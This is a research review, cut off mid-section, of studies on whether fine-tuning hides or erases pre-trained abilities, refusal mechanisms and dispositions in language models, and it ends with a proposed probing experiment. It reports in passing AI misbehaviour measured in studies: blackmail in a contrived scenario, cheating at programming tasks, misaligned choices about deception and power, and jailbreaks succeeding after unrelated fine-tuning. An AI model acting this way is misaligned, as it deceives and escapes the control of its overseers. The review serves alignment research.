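When a fine-tuned model no longer does something its base version could do, a probe can't always show whether the ability is gone. Researchers can test this more directly by changing the model, for example by deleting a handful of neurons. Deleting neurons adds no knowledge, so if the ability returns, fine-tuning must have hidden it without erasing it.

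### Hiding the ability to count

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built small models whose abilities they knew exactly. They made some with Tracr, which converts a short program directly into transformer weights, using a program that counts how often the letter *a* occurs in a string. They also trained transformers with about 3 million parameters on strings from an artificial grammar to do several tasks, including counting a given letter. They then fine-tuned both kinds of model to count the letter *b*.

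In some of the fine-tuning data, b always occurred exactly once more than a, so a model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding 1, without learning to count b's. Jain and colleagues also varied the share of counting examples that involved b in the grammar models' pre-training, from 0.1% to 30%.

One grammar model had almost no practice counting b's, and its fine-tuning data always allowed the shortcut. It counted a's correctly every time before fine-tuning, but after 10,000 steps it did so in only 17.5% of the test strings that didn't fit the shortcut. It counted b's correctly in all the strings that fit the shortcut and in none of the others. Judging by its answers, the model had forgotten how to count a's.

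To find out whether it really had, the researchers used pruning, which means deleting parts of a network. They chose what to delete with this approximation:

change in L ≈ −w · ∂L/∂w

The product w · ∂L/∂w estimates how much L, the loss on counting a's, would fall if the weight w were set to zero. Deleting the weights with the largest products should therefore help most with the old task.

In grammar models that had little training on b, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the counting of a's, provided that fine-tuning had used a low learning rate. Performance on b's fell at the same time. In a Tracr model that had learned the shortcut, deleting a single weight raised accuracy on a's by over 60%. The researchers chose what to delete using correct answers to the old task, which supplied some information, but far too little to build a counting mechanism from nothing.

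Jain and colleagues call the deleted part a wrapper. If f(x) is the number of a's in a string x, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where g is a small extra step such as adding 1. Deleting g leaves f working as before. This is the simplest kind of overlay, and it explains why linear probes could usually still recover the number of a's from the fine-tuned models.

Sometimes a different prompt was enough to recover the pre-trained ability. In another experiment, the grammar models learned several tokens that all meant "count", two of which were used only for counting a's. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to count b's using the main token. Afterwards, the models could no longer count a's when prompted with that token, but they still did so perfectly with either of the two a-only tokens, as long as b had been common enough in pre-training.

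### Why retraining needs a control

Jain and colleagues also retrained the fine-tuned models on the original task, and the ability to count a's returned quickly. This is weak evidence on its own, because a network that can count b's might quickly learn to count a's for the first time. They therefore gave the same training to a control model that had learned to count b's but never a's.

| Model | Steps needed to count a's |
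|---|---|
| Used to count a's, had plenty of practice with b | 100–1,000 |
| Used to count a's, had almost no practice with b | about 3,000 |
| Never counted a's | about 4,500 |

The first row is strong evidence that the ability survived. The difference between 3,000 and 4,500 steps is modest, but the control also needed a higher learning rate, so its actual disadvantage was larger.

The researchers repeated the test with 91-million-parameter models that write children's stories to order. A request can ask for features such as a bad ending or a twist. They fine-tuned the models in three ways to stop them from writing twists, then retrained them on stories that all had one. The control had seen no stories with twists in pre-training. These are the shares of stories in which a classifier detected a twist, for models fine-tuned at the higher of two learning rates:

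| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on stories without twists | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Same, with requests for a twist added to some of them | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Same, with "twist" replacing "foreshadowing" in requests | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Control | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The fairest comparison is between the second model and the control, since both started at 12%. The second model was ahead after 30 and 300 steps, but not after 3,000. Nearly all of these percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only about 16 stories, so no single comparison is strong evidence. The loss is better evidence. On stories with twists, the fine-tuned models' loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached.

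A good control has the same architecture and general competence as the model being tested and lacks only the ability in question. A network with random weights would learn too slowly to be a useful comparison, because it would have to learn English before it could learn about twists. Training a good control takes little compute for a small model, but for a large language model researchers would have to repeat most of the pre-training on filtered text. Without such a control, quick relearning may mean only that any well-trained model can learn the ability easily.

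Even a large advantage over the control doesn't show that the whole ability survived. A model that kept only half of the mechanism would also relearn faster than one that never had any of it. The pruning results are better evidence that the whole ability survived, because deleting neurons can't restore a missing half of the mechanism.

### When fine-tuning damaged the old ability

Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning damaged a pre-trained ability mainly when the learning rate was high or the new task made little use of that ability.

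At the highest learning rate, a Tracr model fine-tuned without the shortcut stopped attending to a's, and gentle retraining didn't bring the ability back. When the shortcut always held, the model kept attending to a's even at that learning rate. This makes sense, because the shortcut requires counting a's, so losing the old mechanism would have raised the fine-tuning loss.

Another Tracr model sorted the letters in a string and then read out the one at a certain rank. The researchers fine-tuned it to read out the letter at a different rank. In principle, only the last step had to change, but at three of the four learning rates, fine-tuning also distorted the sorting.

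In the grammar models, a high learning rate made the number of a's harder for a probe to read, especially if the model had little practice with b. Retraining still restored the ability quickly, even at a low learning rate, so a drop in a probe's score can overstate the damage.

Li and colleagues' results on the boxes task fit this pattern, because the clearest loss was in the container names, which their planners never needed.

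### The same circuit in Llama-7B and its fine-tuned versions

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied a much larger base model, Llama-7B, and three models fine-tuned from it. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on chatbot conversations that users had shared. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were fine-tuned on the same arithmetic data, Goat with LoRA and FLoat by adjusting every weight.

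The task is a simpler version of Tang and colleagues' seven-box task, with one object listed for each box and no moves. The arithmetic models did much better than Llama-7B, although their training had nothing to do with boxes.

The researchers first looked for Llama-7B's circuit, the set of components that do this particular job. They ran the model on a prompt and on a second prompt with a different question, boxes and objects. In the first run, they replaced the signal between a pair of components with the signal from the second run. If this made the right object much less probable, the connection mattered. This left them with 72 attention heads, which work in four steps:

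1. At the first mention of the box in question, some heads collect information about that part of the list.
2. At the box's name in the question, other heads use this to work out the position of the right object in the list.
3. A third group passes that position to the last token.
4. At the last token, a fourth group attends to the object in that position and copies it.

Information about the object therefore stays at the object's own token until the model uses it. Li and colleagues' planners seem to store locations in much the same way.

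To test whether the fine-tuned models use the same heads, Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, so those heads could no longer carry information about the particular prompt.

| Model | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, Llama-7B's circuit only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 |

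Guessing among the seven objects would give an accuracy of 0.14, and random sets of 72 heads scored almost zero. The original circuit accounts for nearly 90% of the arithmetic models' accuracy. When the researchers searched those models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included almost all of the original circuit's heads.

They then used patching between models to find out which step had improved. They gave Llama-7B and an arithmetic model the same prompt and copied the outputs of selected heads from the arithmetic model into Llama-7B as it ran. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the arithmetic model. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the position also helped. This is good evidence that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism, because neither patch would work if the two models encoded this information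 incompatibly.

This evidence comes from only one task, however, and Llama-7B already got two-thirds of the answers right. Training on arithmetic also did not require the model to replace its way of looking up objects in boxes.

### When the base model does badly at first

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier studies found so little change because they chose tasks the models could already do. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five mathematical tasks it did badly. Training every weight raised accuracy from 18% to 79% on addition and subtraction, and from 16% to 92% on continuing number sequences.

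They treated each circuit as a network of nodes (attention heads and other components) and edges (the connections between them). At several checkpoints during fine-tuning, they kept the 5% of edges with the largest estimated effect on the output. In the three tasks they compared most closely, edges changed two to three times as much as nodes, relative to how many of each the circuit had at the start. They conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits mainly by changing the connections between existing components.

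Part of this difference comes from how they measured it. A node can stay in a circuit while most of its edges appear and disappear. An edge that falls just below the cut-off at one checkpoint and returns at the next also counts as two changes.

A practical test suggests that the changes in edges matter. Wang and colleagues gave LoRA a higher rank in the five layers where the edges changed most, and accuracy on addition and subtraction reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they gave the higher rank to five random layers.

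Most of Li and colleagues' planners solved very few puzzles before SFT, so they are more like these models than like Llama-7B on the seven-box task. We should therefore expect SFT on planning to change connections as well as strengthen existing ones. This needn't erase anything, but Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the old connections had supported other abilities, or whether those abilities survived.

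### New ways to refuse

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, found that the training method can affect which mechanism a model acquires. Tsatsos cites their work as a limit on the view that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing computations. They fine-tuned every weight of three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, to refuse harmful requests, using three methods:

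- *Plain SFT* trains on example answers.
- *Reasoning SFT* trains on answers that begin with written reasoning about whether the request is safe.
- *ORPO* trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

For each model, they calculated a refusal direction from harmful and harmless prompts. Plain SFT, ORPO and reasoning SFT all moved this direction away from the base model's. In every model family, the directions from plain SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the one from reasoning SFT.

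Patching also revealed different mechanisms. In the Llama model with plain SFT, the component with the largest effect was an attention head in layer 30 that suppressed refusal (−0.33 on a normalised scale). After reasoning SFT, it was a feed-forward block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) in layer 31 that promoted refusal (+0.90). In Gemma, plain SFT and ORPO spread the effect fairly evenly over many components, while reasoning SFT concentrated it in a few feed-forward blocks. In Qwen, feed-forward blocks dominated after every method.

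Some of the contrast may come from timing. In a model trained to reason first, whether it answers or refuses can be settled after the reasoning is written, so its hidden states may contain less about refusal before that point. The training data also differed somewhat, because ORPO needed a dataset with rejected answers. The measurements are noisy too. When the researchers ran the same Gemma model twice under matched conditions, 18 of 256 harmless prompts were answered in one run and refused in the other.

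A distinct refusal mechanism also doesn't mean that fine-tuning removed anything. In eight of the nine fine-tuned models, patching the first layer already affected refusal. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the models learned during pre-training to recognise harm. If so, the new mechanism may have been added to an old one. To test this, someone would have to disable the new mechanism and see whether the base model's behaviour returns.

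### Splitting a response into pre-trained and fine-tuned parts

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, measure how much fine-tuning contributes to a model's response to a single prompt. Their method needs both the base model and the fine-tuned one. At each layer l, it feeds the fine-tuned model's current hidden state x_l into both versions of the layer:

P_l = f_base(x_l)

F_l = f_tuned(x_l) − f_base(x_l)

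x_{l+1} = x_l + P_l + F_l

P_l is what the base model's layer would have added to the hidden state, and F_l is the difference that fine-tuning makes. The tuning contribution, or TuCo, compares the totals over all layers at the last token:

TuCo = ‖Σ F_l‖ / (‖Σ P_l‖ + ‖Σ F_l‖)

A value of 0 means that fine-tuning contributed nothing, and higher values mean that it contributed more.

TuCo was usually lower for ordinary web text than for chat, and it separated the two with an AUC of at least 0.89 in eight of nine models. It also fell when prompts included jailbreaks, tricks for getting a model to answer harmful requests. In the six models tested for this, TuCo was generally lower when the model answered a harmful request than when it refused.

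The researchers also strengthened or weakened the fine-tuned part by multiplying F_l by a constant at every layer. Increasing F_l by 25% raised one Llama 2 model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. Small adjustments in either direction improved scores on 71% of the tasks in a general knowledge test. The fine-tuned part therefore affects what the model writes, and its strength can vary continuously.

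Comparing only the final hidden states can miss some of this activity. Nuti and colleagues prompted Llama 2 7B with a growing number of example refusals, followed by a harmless question. As they added the first examples, the final hidden states of the base and fine-tuned models became more alike, while TuCo rose.

But TuCo can't show that a pre-trained mechanism has survived, because its split is exact for any two networks with the same structure, whatever fine-tuning did. If fine-tuning had erased a mechanism completely, the base model's layer would still compute that mechanism's output as part of P_l, and F_l would cancel it. A large pre-trained part may therefore come from the base model's weights alone.

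### Differences that appear only after further training

Further training can also reveal effects of pre-training that SFT has hidden. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six models that differed in their data for the last stretch of pre-training. After SFT, they scored within a few points of one another on refusing harmful requests, general ability and instruction following. All six then went through the same round of direct preference optimization, which, like ORPO, trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Their refusal rates diverged, and the model that had seen safety data late in pre-training refused harmful requests most consistently.

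The paper measures the divergence with an F statistic, which compares the variation between models with the variation between repeated runs of the same model. The statistic rose from 3.3 after SFT to 16.4 after preference training, even though all six models had received the same further training. With three runs of each model, 3.3 is slightly above the usual threshold for significance, so the models may not have been quite equal after SFT. Even so, the later increase means that similar behaviour after SFT doesn't show that SFT has removed the effects of different pre-training.

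## Behavioural experiments on whether pre-trained dispositions outlast fine-tuning

From here on, a preference means a systematic leaning in a model's answers, such as a tendency to stay neutral on political questions. Such a leaning does not necessarily behave like the information in the model's hidden states. For example, most of the base models that Gupta and colleagues tested for sycophancy had a clear trace of the user's suggested answer in their hidden states but hardly ever gave that answer.

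Two sets of experiments from 2025 seem to conflict on where these leanings come from. Those on cognitive biases trace them mainly to pre-training, while those on stated opinions show that SFT can set them early in a training run.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data of two models

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from rational judgement. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measured 32 of them in models built from OLMo-7B and T5-11B, two base models with public training data. They scored each bias by comparing a model's answers to paired prompts. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked in one prompt how much of something to allocate, and in the other they first asked whether the model intended to allocate more than 74%, a figure that should not affect the answer. The score is the average difference between the two answers,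 rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Positive scores indicate the expected bias, and negative scores indicate a leaning in the opposite direction.

The instruct version of OLMo learned from Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, and the instruct version of T5 learned from Flan, which combines more than 1,000 language tasks. The two instruct models leaned in opposite directions on some biases. These are the scores for the certainty effect (overvaluing a sure outcome) and for belief bias (letting the believability of a conclusion affect a judgement of whether an argument is valid):

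| Bias | OLMo, base | OLMo, instruct | T5, base | T5, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

To find out whether the base model or the fine-tuning data caused the difference, Itzhak and colleagues swapped the data, a method they call cross-tuning. They fine-tuned each base model on both datasets with LoRA, using three random seeds per combination, for 12 models in total. On the two biases where the instruct versions had opposite signs, most of the models built on OLMo stayed negative and most of those built on T5 stayed positive, whichever dataset they were fine-tuned on.

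The repeated runs were needed because chance affects these scores. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much higher with another. Even after averaging over three seeds, the scores correlated only moderately with those of the original instruct models, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. This is partly because of chance, but also because Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

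### Which models resemble each other

To compare all the biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues wrote each model's scores as a list of 32 numbers, its bias vector. Two models with similar biases have vectors that lie close together. The researchers then divided the models into two groups, first by base model and then by fine-tuning data, and measured how well each division fitted the vectors. One of their measures is the silhouette score, which for a single model is

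s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the model's average distance to the other models in its own group, and b is its average distance to the models in the other group. A score near 1 means the groups are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means a model is about as close to one group as to the other.

| How the models were divided | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
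|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| By fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| At random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Models with the same base were more alike than models with the same fine-tuning data. A clustering algorithm given no information about the models' training split them into two groups that scored no better than the division by base model, with a silhouette score of 0.104. When Itzhak and colleagues used longer vectors with a separate score for each test scenario, the algorithm's groups matched the division by base model with two exceptions. The fine-tuning data also had a small but statistically significant effect on these longer vectors.

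All of these silhouette scores are low, though. Another published measure, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, implies that the choice of base model accounts for only about 20% of the variation in the 32 scores. The fine-tuning data accounts for about 13%, and a random division would account for about 9%.

The comparison also doesn't isolate pre-training data. T5 and OLMo differ in architecture, size and training text, and any of these could make models with the same base resemble each other. Itzhak and colleagues therefore also compared Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which are much more alike. They used six versions that other developers had fully fine-tuned on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a set of conversations shared by chatbot users. These models also grouped by base model more than by fine-tuning data, so the result doesn't depend on LoRA or on the unusual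 pairing of T5 with OLMo. However, this test is looser than the original because it uses only six models, all from outside developers.

The base models' scores complicate the idea that pre-training "planted" the biases. In the table of three biases above, only T5's certainty effect differed significantly from zero before fine-tuning. Itzhak and colleagues assume that pre-training leaves a latent bias that fine-tuning brings out. But a base model that didn't follow the questions would also score near zero, since its answers wouldn't depend on the anchor or the framing. Either way, the swap shows a tendency to become biased in a certain way when fine-tuned. This resembles the inductive bias that Vafa and colleagues measured by fine-tuning many copies of one model, and it differs from a leaning already present in the base model's answers.

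### Opinions that change early in fine-tuning

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked models' opinions through fine-tuning. They fine-tuned every weight of four base models (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion). They trained one copy of each on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, and another on Alpaca, a set of mostly practical tasks that a language model wrote and answered.

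At regular intervals, the researchers asked each model 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. The model answered each question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic, and the researchers averaged these probabilities by topic. On a sample of 100 answers, two of the researchers agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time.

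Drift magnitude is the change in one of these averages between two points in training. Drift time is the fraction of training that passes before the average comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest value. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's share of neutral answers by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Training on Alpaca raised that share by only 0.01 but raised the share of supportive answers by 0.15.

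The first 9% of training on WildChat still covers roughly 69,000 examples, since the full run made three passes through about 256,000. That is nearly seven times as many examples as Li and colleagues used to teach their models to solve the box puzzles.

The models moved towards the opinions in their data. Among the examples that resembled their test questions, Bhatia and colleagues classified 72.3% of those in WildChat as neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca as supportive, using the same method. Neither dataset's creators had set out to teach opinions, but the example answers contained a consistent stance, and the models learned it.

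Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models further with three methods of preference optimisation and reported minimal change on two standard datasets. "Minimal" slightly understates the change, because one method raised support on climate change by 0.27, though most of the shifts they list for three topics were 0.13 or less.

The opinions survived ordinary preference training partly because little in the data opposed them. In the standard datasets, the better and worse answers in each pair usually express similar opinions and differ in style. The researchers wrote 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When they marked the supportive answers as better, direct preference optimization raised the Llama model's support on immigration by 0.53. Under the same conditions, PPO left it unchanged, because that method penalises the model for moving away from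 where SFT left it.

### Why both results can hold

Itzhak and colleagues asked which factor makes many biases similar across models, while Bhatia and colleagues asked how far opinions move in one model. Their measurements also respond very differently to the same change in behaviour. A bias score is the difference between two answers, so any change that affects both equally cancels out. Suppose a model allocates 50% without the anchor and 60% with it, and after fine-tuning it allocates 65% and 75%. Both answers have risen by 15 points, but the anchoring score is still 10 points. If fine-tuning makes a model more neutral or more agreeable in all its answers, a measure of stance will record the whole shift, but a bias score may record none of it.

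The fine-tuning data is also more directly relevant to opinions. WildChat contains thousands of neutral answers that a model can copy. Ordinary instruction data rarely shows the same question with and without an irrelevant number, so it provides little signal for changing how a model responds to the number. We should expect SFT to change the leanings that its examples display and to leave others closer to the base model's.

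The choice of LoRA or full fine-tuning is a less likely explanation, because the Llama-2 and Mistral models were fully fine-tuned and still grouped by base model. Bhatia and colleagues' experiment also includes a swap, since they trained every base model on both datasets. Fine-tuning on WildChat made the models in both families more neutral across topics. A clustering test on these opinions might well group the models by fine-tuning data instead.

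The studies also used different baselines. Itzhak and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with one another, while Bhatia and colleagues measured change from the base model, whose opinions are hard to define. Bhatia and colleagues added "Response:" after each question to prompt the base model to answer. If the continuation doesn't address the question, its "stance" may reflect the format more than any leaning, and some of the measured drift may come from the model learning to answer at all. Comparing the two datasets avoids this problem. Both copies of the Llama model started from the same base model, so the 0.37 gap between their increases in neutral answers must come from fine-tuning, however we interpret the base model's answers.

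Large commercial models seem to acquire much of their behaviour before reinforcement learning. Engels, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) applied SFT alone to the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On tests of moral dilemmas, refusals and cheating at programming tasks, the results closely matched those of the released models, which had also had reinforcement learning. They attribute this to the combination of pre-training and SFT. Because both versions of each model had the same pre-training, the comparison can't show how much each of these two stages contributed.

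The same Google DeepMind team then tried to remove unwanted traits by filtering the SFT data, and found that this often works surprisingly poorly. The traits were expressions of negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived scenario. A trait that survives filtering might come from pre-training or from the examples that passed the filter. A model can pick up a trait from data that never displays it, as when a model acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

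### Changing what a model reads about AI

To test whether a disposition from pre-training lasts, researchers can change the pre-training text and keep the fine-tuning the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with text about AI. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. They used ordinary web text for the first model and similar text with most discussion of AI filtered out for the second. For the other two, they added about 1% of synthetic documents to ordinary text. These documents showed AI systems facing difficult choices and behaving well in one model's training data and badly in the other's.

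The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, such as whether to make a successor model loyal to its developers' goals or to the current model's own. The synthetic documents covered situations from some of these questions. The researchers held back the rest, which they had drawn from textbooks, to see whether the effect would spread. These are the shares of misaligned choices before any fine-tuning:

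| Pre-training text | Questions with related documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same SFT, on 2.15 million conversations, and the same direct preference optimization. When the models were given a system prompt instructing them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one pre-trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on the questions with related documents, compared with 34% for the one pre-trained on ordinary text. A difference created in pre-training therefore lasted through a large amount of later training.

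The model pre-trained on text about badly behaved AI changed more during fine-tuning. Beforehand it made the most misaligned choices, but afterwards it made fewer than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. The pre-training text still affected the final model, but in the opposite direction, so someone who measured only the base models would have wrongly expected this model to end up the more misaligned of the two.

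As with the cognitive biases, the well-behaved model's leaning lasted through fine-tuning that rarely dealt with it. The safety examples in the fine-tuning data mostly concerned users' requests for harmful content, while the test concerned deception and the pursuit of power by AI systems.

### How far the effect reaches

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tries to reproduce these effects in a model about the size of the company's o4-mini reasoning model. Starting from a model that had finished ordinary pre-training, the researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, a second on the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. They then gave all three SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, but no safety training.

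On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. On tests that used ordinary chat, the two models trained on the extra documents scored about the same as each other on all but two measures. On one of those measures, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI did better. On tests where the model acted as an agent, such as programming problems that it could pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores didn't differ significantly.

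The effect was clear on questions resembling the documents but disappeared in more realistic situations. Tice and colleagues used only two-choice questions, so their result may not extend beyond such questions either. But the OpenAI researchers added the documents only at the end of pre-training, and they note that earlier training might have a more lasting effect.

The evidence on timing is mixed. After fine-tuning, Tice and colleagues' model made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time if it had been trained on the good examples throughout pre-training, and 15.2% if it had been trained on them only in a short extra stage at the end, with about a tenth as much synthetic text. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found a much larger advantage for an early start. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens and inserted short first-person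 comments into about 10% of the documents. Another language model wrote the comments, judging each document by a written list of values called the constitution. One model was trained on the comments throughout pre-training, and another was trained on the same comments only in the last stage.

The researchers gave the models identical SFT, then compared the probabilities each model gave to the two options in a set of moral dilemmas. The model that had seen the comments early chose the risky option less often, by 19 percentage points than the model that had seen them late and by 18 points than a model that had never seen them. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the other two models favoured learning and creativity. Late comments worked at least as well as early ones for resistance to jailbreaks.

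The findings on timing may conflict because the training texts differed in how closely they resembled the tests. Tice and colleagues' documents described situations much like those in their questions, and adding such text late may be enough to change the answers. Minder and colleagues' comments never dealt with the dilemmas in their test, so the model had to apply the values to something new. Scale also matters, because in a smaller model trained on 100 billion tokens, an early start gave an advantage of only about 4 points on the dilemmas. Each version was trained only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

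### Dispositions that depend on the right fine-tuning

The advantage in Minder and colleagues' experiment appeared only when the SFT data resembled the early comments. Their standard data consisted of answers that a language model had written from the same constitution, in the same first-person manner as the comments. When they used the same questions with ordinary answers, the early comments no longer gave a comparable gain on the dilemmas. Ordinary SFT may have erased the disposition, or it may have trained the model to answer in a way that didn't draw on it. Jain and colleagues' experiments with counting show that the two can easily look alike in a model's behaviour. Training the model on a little of the matching data after ordinary SFT would help distinguish them, provided a control model without the early comments had the same extra training.

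Minder and colleagues found direct evidence that something from pre-training survives SFT. They removed every example that cited a particular article of the constitution from the SFT data, then tested the model on questions where that article applied. Averaged over five articles, the model with early comments still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate. A model that had never seen the comments didn't cite it at all, as expected, since it couldn't have known the article existed. The test therefore shows that the model remembered the article and could bring it up in ordinary answers, while the 79% drop shows how much this behaviour normally depends on SFT.

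The researchers also trained the finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching, unrelated to values. All the models became less aligned, but those with early comments still did better on the dilemmas. The models lost most of their resistance to jailbreaks. On one set of harmful requests, the success rate of attacks rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early comments gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2%.

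Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training can't install values that a model didn't learn in pre-training, but their results don't support such a general claim. They tried only a limited range of SFT data on fairly small models, and Bhatia and colleagues changed models' stated opinions substantially with SFT alone. The evidence does suggest that values are harder to add late in training if the model has to apply them to unfamiliar choices.

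### How widely fine-tuning spreads

Pre-training can also affect how far the results of fine-tuning spread. A model fine-tuned to give bad answers on one narrow subject may start to give bad answers on others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of misaligned examples in the pre-training of models on an artificial dataset, then fine-tuned them on misaligned answers in one area. The pre-training share had the largest effect on the hardest task, which the models had learned least well. On that task, the rate of misaligned answers in other areas rose from about 7% to 15% as the share of misaligned examples in pre-training rose from 32.5% to 100%. On the easiest task, the rate stayed between 15% and 18%.

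*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's hidden states on the test prompts before fine-tuning partly predicted how aligned its answers to those prompts would be afterwards. The fine-tuning data also affected how aligned the answers were.

Such predictions are useful to developers. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to anticipate how training will shape its models' alignment. It is also unclear how far the rapid changes that Bhatia and colleagues measured would spread. They asked models direct questions about contested topics, and their fine-tuning data contained many similar questions. A model could learn to answer such questions about immigration neutrally and still favour one side when it summarises a news story about it.

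## How to test base models directly, and what limits the comparison

None of the studies so far measured how readable goal facts and world facts are at the same token in both a base model and a copy fine-tuned from exactly those weights. Anyone can now download models that make this possible. The test proposed here combines designs from the earlier studies.

### The puzzles

The boxes task suits this test because its levels of abstraction differ in content, but it needs two changes. First, the puzzles should stop only at states with a single best action. If the agent has to take two objects from the same container, either could come next, and a probe that predicts the other one would lose points for a reasonable answer. Second, the probes should predict the location of one object at a time, to avoid the all-or-nothing scoring that lowered the scores for world facts in the study by Li and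 colleagues.

Each puzzle would have two variants. In one, a coin that the plan never touches starts in a different distant container and has to stay there. In the other, the desired arrangement changes so that the agent has to handle a different object next. If a model carries only goal facts to the last token, its hidden state there should hardly change in the first variant but should change in the second.

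### Choosing the base models

Four open families offer true base models in several sizes, with checkpoints saved during training:

| Family | Sizes | Pre-training text |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | eight, 70 million to 12 billion parameters | the same 300 billion tokens at every size |
| OLMo 2 | four, 1 to 32 billion | 4 trillion tokens at 7 billion parameters, 6 trillion at 32 billion |
| Olmo 3 | two, 7 and 32 billion | up to 5.9 trillion tokens |
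| Olmicro | five, 275 million to 2.7 billion | 423 billion to 5.07 trillion tokens, depending on size |

Olmicro is the newest. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which also makes the OLMo models, released it on November 30, 2026 with 1,707 checkpoints. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents it as a successor to Pythia, whose largest model scores around chance on a standard test of general knowledge and can process only 2,048 tokens at once.

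However, Olmicro has an unusual design in which four-fifths of the layers are recurrent. These layers pass a running summary of the text from token to token instead of looking back at earlier tokens, so a fact could be in that summary without being in the hidden state that a probe reads. Pythia is therefore the better choice for a first test. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 can serve as a more capable model, and Olmicro can be used later to check whether the result depends on the architecture.

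Small Pythia models may be too weak for this test. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) left out those below 410 million parameters because they performed poorly. It sampled about 20 checkpoints per model, as did *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025). A similar number would be enough here, but the checkpoints should cover all of pre-training, because a model's behavior can change late. Biderman and colleagues found that, in Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy began to depend on how often the relevant terms occurred in the training text only after 45% of training.

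### Making the fine-tuned copies

The researchers would fine-tune two copies of each base model with LoRA. The planning copy would learn to write correct plans for the box puzzles. The unrelated copy would get the same number of examples, of similar length, for a different task. Correcting the spelling in film reviews would be safer than arithmetic, because Prakash and colleagues found that models trained on arithmetic became better at looking up objects in boxes.

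The unrelated copy, trained on spelling, is the more direct test of whether fine-tuning washes out the base model's preference. Training on plans rewards a model for carrying goal facts forward, so the planning copy would probably do this whatever the base model preferred. Training on spelling doesn't particularly favor keeping or losing that preference.

Making the copies also avoids the risk that a downloaded pair may not match exactly. *Coopshift* (2026) notes that the SFT version of SmolLM2, another small open model, came from a parent with a longer context than the base model the paper tested. Even with the right parent, a developer can update the files under the same name, so *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) records an exact identifier for every version it downloaded.

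### Giving every model the same states

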